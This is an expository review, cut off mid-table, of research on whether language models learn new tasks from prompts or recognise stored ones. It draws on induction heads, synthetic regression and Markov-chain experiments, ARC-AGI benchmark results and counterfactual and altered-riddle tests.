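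Training data matters more when the match is approximate. In their 13-billion-weight model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that passed the test on random tokens and also did more abstract work. One followed a sentence through its English, French and German versions. Another handled lists such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number showed whether a line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. From each colon, it directed about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the same type, often with different words. To do this, the model had to treat June and April as alike, which it learned from its training text. A defender of the retrieval view can fairly say that such a head depends on stored knowledge, but that knowledge is about which things are alike, and the answer still comes from the prompt.

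The two sources can also compete for the same task. Kapl and colleagues trained networks on sequences of eight handwritten characters with labels, then one more character to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, and the prompt always contained a labelled example of the final character, so a network could either find the label in the prompt or remember it. They tested the first ability with new characters whose labels changed from one sequence to the next, and the second with familiar characters that had no example in the prompt. An ordinary twelve-layer network first became good at using the prompt, then gradually lost some of that ability as it memorized the labels. The reverse happened on the 113-hour clock, where longer training replaced stored answers with a general method.

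## Learning a new task from examples in the prompt

An induction head copies an answer already in the prompt, but most people who put examples in a prompt want the model to work out what the examples have in common and apply it to a new case. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) describes a prompt that pairs *maison* with "house" and *chat* with "cat", then ends with *chien*. A model that answers "dog" need not have learned any French from the prompt, because it learned French in training and the two pairs only indicate that the task is translation. If the examples followed a newly invented rule, the model would have to learn the rule from the examples.

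*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two abilities, *task recognition* and *task learning*. In task recognition, the examples help the model identify a task it already knows. In task learning, the model learns a new rule from how the examples pair inputs with answers. Chollet's description of a prompt as a search query for a stored program fits task recognition much better than task learning. If models can also learn tasks, their weights must hold some procedure for working out rules.

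### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

With an ordinary prompt, recognising a task and learning it from the examples lead to the same answer, so experimenters change the labels to tell them apart. Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a new one to mark. If experimenters flip the labels, so that every glowing review is marked "negative", a model that only recognises the task will still mark a new glowing review "positive", while a model that learns from the examples will mark it "negative". Random labels leave no rule to learn, so any success beyond guessing comes from recognition. If the labels are "0" and "1", nothing in the prompt names the task, and only the examples show which number goes with which reviews.

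Pan and colleagues ran the tests with random and meaningless labels on three families of language models, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, with between 350 million and 175 billion weights, and averaged the results over 16 sets of classification problems. With eight randomly labelled examples, the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above guessing, and larger models and longer prompts barely improved on that. With meaningless labels, small models mostly scored lower than they did with random labels, but accuracy rose steeply as the models and prompts grew. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models in the test did as well when the labels were numbers as when they were the real words. They reassigned the numbers at random for every prompt, because models tend to treat even "0" as negative.

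So the large models used the pairs, though they may have learned very little from them. A model that can already tell praise from complaint only has to find out which of the two is called 0. The models improved less when they had to judge whether one sentence implies another, which is a harder distinction to make. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might connect the patterns in a prompt to concepts it stored in training, which would make this learning an advanced form of recognition.

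The two abilities seem to be partly separate. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities compete during training, and that models with stronger competition are worse at in-context learning.

### Functions that the network has never met

Garg and colleagues avoided the problem of stored concepts by training transformers from scratch only on arithmetic. Each input x was a list of 20 random numbers, and its answer was w · x, where w was a hidden list of 20 weights that changed with every training prompt. The network was given a series of inputs with their answers and had to predict the answer for one more input.

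If each input had two numbers instead of 20, a prompt could show that (1, 0) gives 2 and (0, 1) gives 3. The hidden weights are then 2 and 3, so (4, 5) gives 4 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 23. Copying the answer from the nearest example would give 3. The best method for this problem is *least squares*, which finds the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples.

The trained network was nearly as accurate as least squares on lists of weights that were not in its training data. On a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1, its error was 0.02 after 20 examples, when least squares becomes exact, and 0.0006 after 40. Methods that averaged the answers of the nearest examples did far worse.

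Garg and colleagues also tested whether the network could have been looking up a stored list of weights. It had been trained on 32 million lists, but using the closest of these in place of a new list would still give an error of about 0.2. When they trained a network on only 10,000 lists, the closest would have given an error of about 0.5, yet the network did about as well as before. The network could in principle produce any new list by combining 20 stored ones in the right proportions, but finding those proportions is the same calculation as fitting the weights directly.

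The method also worked when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. Doubling the size of the final input, or shrinking it to a sixteenth, didn't increase the error much. Other networks learned harder families of functions in the same way. One family was decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. From 100 examples, a network learned unseen trees better than standard tree-learning algorithms did.

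These networks therefore learned a new function from the prompt, using a procedure they had learned by training on millions of problems of the same type. A network trained only on linear functions has learned how to fit linear functions. Fitting a new one counts as learning a new task if "task" means the function with a particular list of weights, but not if it means the whole family.

### How many tasks the training data contains

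In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of different training tasks. They drew the hidden weights from a fixed set and used up to 16 examples per prompt, each pairing a list of eight numbers with a slightly noisy answer. In this setting, they could calculate exactly how an ideal recogniser and an ideal learner would behave.

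The ideal recogniser knows the lists in the set and blends them according to how well each fits the prompt:

ŵ = Σ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here wᵢ is the i-th stored list, Eᵢ is its total squared error on the examples in the prompt, and σ² measures the noise. This is the retrieval view as a formula. The ideal learner ignores the set and uses *ridge regression*, a form of least squares that pulls the weights slightly towards zero to allow for noise:

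ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X holds the inputs from the prompt, one per row, y holds their answers, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose there is only one weight, the recogniser's set contains the weights 1 and 2, and the prompt shows that an input of 1 gives 5 and an input of 2 gives 10. These examples fit a weight of 5, so the answer for 3 should be 15. The recogniser has no 5 in its set, so it relies almost entirely on 2, the closer of its two weights, and predicts 6. Ridge regression with σ² = 0.25, the value used in the experiments, predicts about 14.3.

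Networks trained on up to about 64 lists behaved like the recogniser, predicting very well for those lists and badly for new ones. As the number of lists grew, the networks moved towards ridge regression, and the behaviour changed over between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. More training on the same lists made a network more like the recogniser below that range and more like the learner above it.

Training rewards the recogniser most, because it has the lowest possible error on the training tasks. Networks above the threshold instead used ridge regression, which is somewhat less accurate on those tasks but also works on new lists. The likely reason is the one Varma and colleagues gave for clock arithmetic, that a general method needs smaller weights than storage once there is enough to store. Consistent with this explanation, stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, and networks with more layers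 or longer vectors, which have more room to store lists, needed more tasks before they generalised.

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, found that varied training also helped on a harder problem. Their networks had to answer what-if questions about noisy lines. If the examples show a slope of 2 and one case has an input of 3 and an output of 7, the noise in that case was 1, so with an input of 10 the output would have been 21. The network has to infer the slope from all the examples and copy the noise from one of them. Transformers did this for new slopes, and their error was lower when their training data was more varied. Extra examples didn't help networks without attention layers.

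### Four strategies in one small network

These experiments compared networks with ideal methods without examining the networks' internals. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the circuits behind recognition and learning in a two-layer transformer. Their tasks were *Markov chains*, random sequences in which the probability of each next symbol depends only on the current one. Every chain used the same ten symbols but had its own 10×10 table of probabilities. The researchers trained the network to predict each next symbol in sequences generated from a fixed set of random tables, then tested it on sequences from new tables.

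Suppose the prompt is A B A B A B C A. Half of the symbols are A, so a network that counts single symbols would give A a probability of one half as the next symbol. A network that counts pairs would predict B, because B has followed A every time. Both methods work on any chain. A network could instead use the same counts to identify which of its training chains it is reading, then predict from its stored copy of that chain's table. This needs a shorter prompt, because picking one chain from a known set takes less evidence than estimating a whole table, but it fails on new chains.

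| Strategy | What the network takes from the prompt | Where the prediction comes from | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalise, single symbols | How often each symbol occurs | The same frequencies | The first attention layer averages over the prompt, and the first MLP layer turns the average into a prediction |
| Generalise, pairs | Which symbols have followed the current one | The same frequencies | The two attention layers form an induction head |
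| Memorise, single symbols | How often each symbol occurs | Stored tables of the chains that fit | The first attention layer averages over the prompt, and the MLP layers combine the average with the current symbol to retrieve a table |
| Memorise, pairs | Which pairs occur | Stored tables of the chains that fit | The first MLP layer encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the second MLP layer retrieves a table |

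Gibson and colleagues identified the circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with an average and measuring how much the predictions changed. Networks reduced to little more than these circuits kept much of their performance.

A network's final strategy depended on the number of chains and the length of training. Every network began by counting single symbols. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorised them, at first telling them apart by single symbols and gradually switching to pairs. Networks trained on more chains suddenly formed an induction head and predicted well on new chains. Of 64 networks trained on exactly 94 chains, some generalised early, others never did, and few fell in between.

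They explain this threshold as a race between the induction head and memorisation. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. If so, slowing the induction head or speeding up memorisation should raise the threshold. Gibson and colleagues roughly doubled the threshold by slowing the learning of the induction head, and raised it tenfold by giving the network the identity of each chain, which made memorising easier.

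A network that generalised sometimes stopped doing so later in training. With between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the network used the induction head for a while and then went back to recognising stored chains, because recognition gives a lower error on the training data. Above about 7,000 chains, it seems unable to store enough tables to make the change worthwhile. That figure is an extrapolation, and a second estimate was about 5,000. Kapl and colleagues' network for labelling handwritten characters also lost some of its ability to use the prompt as training went on. A model may therefore learn tasks from its prompt at one stage of training and only recognise them at a later one.

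### Vectors that stand for a task

Large language models also hold compact representations of tasks, such as the function vector for opposites. Hendel's group calls them *task vectors*. They are evidence for recognition, because one vector can trigger a task in a prompt that doesn't explain it only if the rest of the model can already carry it out.

In Gibson and colleagues' memorising network, the average that the second attention layer computes works like a label for the chain. When they took this vector from a sequence of chain B and inserted it while the network was reading chain A, the network predicted by chain B's table. Identifying one of 64 chains takes only 6 bits, whereas describing a chain takes 90 independent probabilities. During training, the vectors came to hold nearly all the information needed to identify the chain. A simple decoder could read from them which chain was likely,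 but it had much less success with the frequencies of pairs.

But a task vector can also describe a rule that was not in the network's training data. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network without induction heads, in which all information about the chain had to pass through such a vector. When the vector had room for about 100 numbers, one for each entry in the table, and training included very many chains, the network predicted new chains almost as well as possible. When training included few chains, the network used labels instead, even though the vector had room for a full description. So finding a task vector in a language model doesn't show whether the model selects a stored task or describes a new one. Gibson and colleagues add that nobody has yet traced the circuit that produces these vectors in a large model.

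### Puzzles designed to be new

Raventós and colleagues could list every task their networks had trained on. Nobody can do that for a large language model, so Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, is meant to contain only new tasks. People write each grid puzzle around its own rule, and the official scores come from puzzles that ARC Prize does not publish. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the solver typically sees three worked examples and has two attempts.

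Language models that answer without written reasoning have done badly on the first version of the ARC test. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20 per cent for five years, until 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that even the newest models of this type still did poorly in March 2026, and suggests this is because they can only recall and interpolate patterns from training. If so, a language model answering in a single pass mostly recognises tasks similar to those it was trained on.

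Reasoning models do much better, but they scored poorly at first on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about ten times as long. ARC Prize put OpenAI's o3 at 3 per cent in May 2025. Faisal reports that by December 2026, four teams in ARC Prize's competition had passed 85 per cent, and the best had reached 91.25 per cent. Competition results are weaker evidence about learning from a prompt, because leading entries in earlier years also adjusted their weights for each puzzle.

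Models may also score highly on the grid puzzles by recognising familiar patterns. ARC Prize believes that the leading models have trained on many similar puzzles, and Gemini's unprompted use of the test's colour code supports this. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, most of the unpublished puzzles would closely resemble some in the training data. Garg and colleagues could rule out recognition in their experiments by measuring the distance to the nearest stored list of weights, but no one has a similar measure for puzzles.

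ARC-AGI-3, the version made of small video games, has more safeguards. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The designers require each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the test. They check whether a single program could solve two of the games and be no more than half the combined length of two separate programs. If it could, the games probably share too much. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so random moves earn little.

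Under these conditions the leading models scored less than 1 per cent in March 2026. The table shows how quickly scores rose after that. It gives ARC Prize's results on its standard setup and on a second setup that keeps more of a model's earlier reasoning.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | under 1% | no result |
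| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no result |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can learn new tasks while its weights stay fixed. The benchmark's games included no worked examples, so the model had to produce its own by acting.

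### What the network does and what the setup adds

The two columns differ because of the *harness*, the program that shows the game to the model, sends its moves back to the game and controls what the model can remember between moves. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

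Memory also affected GPT-6 Astra's scores. On the standard setup, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted its score from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent. On the adapted setup, it scored between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent at every level from medium upwards. Most of the extra reasoning on the standard setup had apparently gone into recovering what the model had already worked out. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none. The model therefore did not need to reason at length before each move, as long as it could build on its earlier work.

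TNW's headline overstates the case, because this harness supplies memory but no knowledge of the games. The model wrote any rules the record contains. Other harnesses contribute part of the method. *ARC Prize 2025* describes one from the company Poetiq, whose program instructs a model to check its solutions to a grid puzzle and revise them repeatedly in response to feedback. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent, and the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to 31 dollars.

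Garg and colleagues' network inferred a new function in a single pass, with no written steps. GPT-6.2 Astra plays a game over many passes, and each pass can use the notes from earlier ones. With this memory, the model might recognise something familiar in each pass, such as a block that stops at a wall, and build up an unfamiliar set of rules in its notes. The games' designers allow only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, so the games could be new combinations of mechanics the model learned in training. In that case, the weights would supply the mechanics and a way of testing and combining them, and the new rules would exist only in the notes.

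ARC Prize's scores can't distinguish this from inference inside the network. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims made for language models, accepts that Astra builds symbolic models of the games, but says the key question is how robust this ability is and complains that little is known about how the system works. Gibson and colleagues showed what information their network took from a sequence by swapping one vector for another. The equivalent experiment on GPT-6.2 Astra would swap its internal activity between two games while keeping its written notes the same, and only OpenAI has the access to do that.

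## Tasks with the rules changed

Nobody can check whether a new puzzle resembles something in a large language model's training text. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Reasoning or Reciting?* by starting with tasks that were certain to be familiar. They changed one rule of each task, told the model about the change and measured how far its accuracy fell.

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function f_w that turns an input x into an output y under a set of conditions w. For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the number base. Most held-out tests keep w fixed and try new values of x. Wu and colleagues changed w instead, which produces a *counterfactual variant* of the task. The variant can appear in the training text, as long as it is rarer there than the usual version. A model whose procedure can take w as an input should do about as well on both versions,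 while a model whose procedure works only for the usual w should do worse on the variant.

Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so "10" means nine. In 27 + 36, the units add up to thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so the last digit is 4 and the 1 is carried. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 64, where base 10 gives 63. The columns, the right-to-left order and the carrying work as in base 10, but some single-digit sums are written differently. Of the 81 pairs of digits from 0 to 8, 45 add up to less than nine and are unaffected, while the other 36 change. A model that finds last digits from stored base-10 sums, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, would end this answer in 3.

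The table shows one changed version of each of the eleven tasks, with GPT-4's accuracy in per cent. GPT-4 was prompted to think step by step, except when writing programs.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Usual | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Predicting a program's output | Python counts list items from 0 | Counts from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
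| Writing programs | Counts from 0 | Counts from 1 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Finding a sentence's main subject and verb | English word order | Verb at the end | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises that fit common sense | Premises that violate it | 98.8 | 82.7 |
| Locating objects in a room | Usual compass directions | Directions rotated by 90° | 98.0 | 24.0 |
| Drawing objects with code | Upright | Upside down | 86.0 | 51.0 |
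| Fingering guitar chords | Standard tuning | Lowest string tuned to F, not E | 42.5 | 12.5 |
| Naming a note in a famous tune | C major | Other keys | 64.3 | 44.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Usual starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Numbers all the same or all different | Exactly two numbers the same | 100.0 | 61.0 |

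GPT-4 did worse on every changed version. It usually stayed well above guessing, though not in chess, where guessing would score 50.

A model could also fail because it ignored or misunderstood the new rule. To test for this, Wu and colleagues added a *comprehension check*, an easier question whose answer depends on the same rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows numbers such as 18 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 got 90 per cent of these right, so misunderstanding explains little of its drop in addition. It may explain more of the drop for the early version of Claude in the study, which got only 47.5 per cent right.

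### Addition in five bases

The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2 on 1,000 sums in each of five bases. Outside base 10, they used only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so a model that added in base 10 anyway would score 0. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
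| GPT-4, answer only | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4, step by step, 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 12.6 | 9.8 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| Claude, step by step | 1.4 | 0.9 | 98.7 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| PaLM-2, step by step | 1.1 | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

GPT-4 was better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. It also did better on more common variants of other tasks. In a guitar task, it scored 25.8 per cent when the lowest string was tuned down to D, a popular alternative, but 12.5 per cent when it was tuned up to F. Swapping north and south lowered its score less than any other change of directions, possibly because some plotting software inverts the vertical axis.

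Worked examples that spelled out the column method in words closed much of the gap. Sixteen of them raised GPT-4's score in base 9 from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent, though the gains were levelling off by then, and a single example lowered the scores in bases 11 and 16. Sixteen two-digit sums also contain up to 32 single-digit sums in the new base, so the examples may have given GPT-4 single-digit sums it lacked as well as helping it find a method it already had.

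Wu and colleagues also tried longer numbers. When they went from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 83.4 per cent in base 10, and from 74.0 to 9.1 per cent in base 16. They took the slow decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation, because longer sums are no harder for a model that has stored the answers. But GPT-4 is unlikely to have stored the sums of all 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and accuracy would also decline slowly in a model that adds column by column and rarely makes a mistake. The result shows that GPT-4 added more reliably in base 10 than in base 16, possibly by using a stored table of single-digit sums within a general method.

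The models that did best on the usual tasks mostly also did best on the changed ones, and sums that were harder in one base were harder in the others. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that some ability carries over, and conclude that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum".

### Other explanations for the gap

The changed tasks may simply be harder. Base 11 has an extra digit to handle, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Wu and colleagues accept that there may be no objective way to measure difficulty. But GPT-4 did better in base 16, which has six extra digits, than in base 9 or 11, so this kind of difficulty can't be the main cause of the lower scores. The objection is stronger for the tunes, because a musician asked for the fifth note of a song in an unusual key might recall it in the familiar key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one.

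People might also do worse in base 9, at least in a hurry, but Wu and colleagues did not test them. They suggest that people can adapt to new conditions but may need time, and that models should be given time too. Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step answers and adding worked examples both gave it more room to work, but it still did worse under the changed rules. The models of 2023 had not been trained to write out long reasoning, as later models were, so this was a weak test of what extra time can do.

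Wu and colleagues argue that a learner with a general concept of addition should be able to apply it to other bases, as physicists use their mathematics to describe universes unlike our own. This is their answer to critics who might find the result trivial because any learner does better on what it has practised most. Their test is demanding, since even a calculator that is right on every base-10 sum would fail it.

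The scores may also overstate how much skill transfers to the changed tasks. The internet contains upside-down drawings and base-9 arithmetic, so models have had some training on these tasks. In a logic problem that replaces "dogs" with "headphones", a model could put "dogs" back and solve the familiar problem. This may be why the logic scores held up comparatively well.

### Common tasks and probable answers

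In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in what models are trained to do. A system trained to predict internet text should do better on tasks that are common in that text. It should also do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks with exactly one right answer, where likelihood is irrelevant.

One task was a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is a well-known internet convention, over 100 times as common in online text as a shift of 12. Asked to decode "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 succeeded with a shift of 13. With a shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", a fluent sentence with little connection to the letters it had received. GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion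 from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

The likelihood of the answer affected accuracy even when the task stayed the same. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of simple cipher messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, it got 97 per cent right when the answer was probable and 53 per cent when it was improbable. The likelihood of the input had a smaller effect.

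An exact letter-shifting procedure would be equally accurate for every message, so GPT-4 was not running one. But it may have combined an unreliable shifting procedure with a strong expectation about which English text is likely. That would produce both its fluent wrong answers and its lower accuracy when the correct answer was improbable text.

The advantage for common tasks is harder to interpret because both the retrieval view and the general-procedure view predict it. McCoy's experiments show that task frequency affects performance, but they don't show why it does.

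The effects shrank but did not disappear when OpenAI trained models to reason. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave o1-preview some of the same tasks. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions, whereas earlier models had shown large gaps on at least some tasks. Because many of its scores were near 100 per cent, the researchers made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. When the messages were less probable, it was better at the 13-place cipher than the 12-place one.

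The likelihood of the answer still clearly affected accuracy. In the cipher task, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It also wrote more hidden reasoning for rare tasks, even when it solved them. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters. A model can therefore score well on a changed task but need more reasoning for it than for the original.

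### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Psychologists had a similar dispute about analogies. If a b c d changes to a b c e, most people say i j k l should change to i j k m, because they replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 university students on most problems of this type.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) repeated the test with made-up alphabets in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They printed the alphabet in the prompt, with 2 to 20 letters moved or with symbols in place of letters. One of these alphabets might contain the run b f z t n and end in p d i c s e. If b f z t changes to b f z n, then p d i c should change to p d i s, because s follows c.

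On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply as the alphabets became less familiar. Across all the alphabets, people averaged 75.4 per cent, GPT-3 48.8 and GPT-4 45.2. The gap was smaller on problems with an added complication, such as a reversed target string, because people found them hard too. With one such complication, people scored 35.8 per cent and GPT-3 33.3.

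The models had understood the new alphabets, at least in part. When Lewis and Mitchell asked which letter came next, GPT-4 was always right, even for letters that had moved. When they asked which letter came before, it was right 97 per cent of the time.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to an earlier version of this work. They argued that shuffled alphabets require counting each letter's position in the list, which language models are known to do badly. To separate counting from analogy, they tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to find the letters' positions without being told to. It solved 70 of 120 problems, about the same rate as people, while GPT-4 without code did much worse. It did equally well with a newly shuffled alphabet, so it had not memorised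 the published problems.

The comparison is flawed because the prompt in the version without code told GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code could also write out its reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from writing out steps. Lewis and Mitchell also reject the premise that the problems need counting, since a solver only has to find c in the printed alphabet and read the letter after it.

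That operation is very close to what an induction head does, which could explain why the models were so good at naming the next letter. The same operation would not help them find the previous letter, and rules that step backwards were harder for models in several experiments. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports that, even with the ordinary alphabet, a small Gemma model got the changed letter right only 23.6 per cent of the time after two examples of such a rule.

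Counting can't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results either. In grids of digits with one missing entry, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0 to 47.7 per cent when the gap was no longer always in the bottom right corner, while people did slightly better. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4 or people. A model can fill a gap at the end of the grid by continuing the text, as it was trained to do, but a gap in the middle also depends on what comes after it.

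In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) also tested children aged seven to nine. They used very short strings from three alphabets, the third of which was a row of symbols beginning * @ % !. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
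| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The children did worse than most of the models in the Latin alphabet, but their scores did not drop when the letters changed. Claude 3.5 was good at naming neighbouring symbols in all three alphabets, but its analogies got worse when the alphabet changed, so it had trouble combining that knowledge with the rest of the problem. The models had at most ten tokens for each answer, so the experiment measures what they could do without writing out intermediate steps.

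*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B became less accurate as more letters of the alphabet changed position. A model that always used the ordinary alphabet would show the same gradual decline, because when only two letters move, most short strings don't contain either of them. The decline fits the local generalisation that Chollet expects, but the comparison with people is stronger evidence.

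### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published results for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 on Wu and colleagues' eleven tasks, or on the shuffled alphabets with reasoning mode on and off. The scores from 2023 and 2024 are for GPT-4 and its contemporaries. GPT-6.2 Astra works out the rules of unfamiliar games and writes them down, so it is unlikely to have much trouble with a stated rule such as "use base 9".

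*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gives partial evidence on the models in between. It reports results for two small models trained with rewards for correct answers. When the problems stated rules contrary to fact, one model's score fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent and the other's from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent. Reward training therefore doesn't remove the gap by itself, at least in models with 3 to 7 billion weights.

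*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changes facts in a database instead of rules, while keeping the wording of each question and the steps needed to answer it. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on the true and altered databases when it only had to look up an entry. On harder questions, its accuracy was 10.13 points lower with the altered data, and on the hardest it was 18.92 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost less on the hardest questions, falling from 94.59 to 89.19 per cent. Both models are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. As with o1-preview, familiar material affected the answers mainly when the task was difficult.

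Larger models also struggle with open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact were different. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second, at 59.11. These questions require working through long chains of consequences, though, so the scores may reflect the difficulty of the questions more than any reliance on the usual facts.

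Even a perfect score in an unfamiliar base would not show that a model can add directly in that base. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes responses to Wu and colleagues' addition prompt for 66 + 50 in base 7. One response gives 116, the base-10 answer. Another converts the numbers to base 10, where they are 48 and 35, adds them to get 83, and converts the result back to 146, which is correct. It then gets 146 again by adding the columns in base 7. Solving the problem by conversion requires only base-10 arithmetic and a method for changing bases. A model that does this uses its written steps to combine procedures it already had into one that works in any base.

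## Familiar puzzles with the answer changed

In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. This edit makes the question easier, so a model's wrong answer can't be due to extra difficulty, whereas some of the lower scores on Wu and colleagues' changed rules may have been.

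A model could fail the edited riddle for three reasons. It might have no procedure for answering it. It might have one but give the stored answer to the famous version. Or it might apply a method it learned for the famous version, such as looking for a second meaning of a word, even though the method no longer fits. An overall score can't distinguish these explanations. Knowing which wrong answer the model gave, and whether it can solve the same problem in unfamiliar words, helps.

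### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, but one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg.

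Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered every question ten times. They got 84.9 per cent of the real riddles right and 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. A hundred adults, who answered six questions each, got 50.5 per cent of the real riddles right and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones. People often missed the trick in the real riddles. In 90.8 per cent of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model answered as though there were a trick when the plain reading was enough.

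The comparison with people is limited because the researchers discarded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, so the remaining participants had no stored answer to repeat. Someone who knows the egg riddle by heart might also mention the basket before noticing that only five people took an egg.

To measure what the models had stored, the researchers gave them the first 40 per cent of each real riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve its altered version. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 for the real riddle and 0.76 for the altered one. The table gives the results for five of the models, in per cent.

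| Model | Riddles continued almost word for word | Real riddles right | Altered riddles right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
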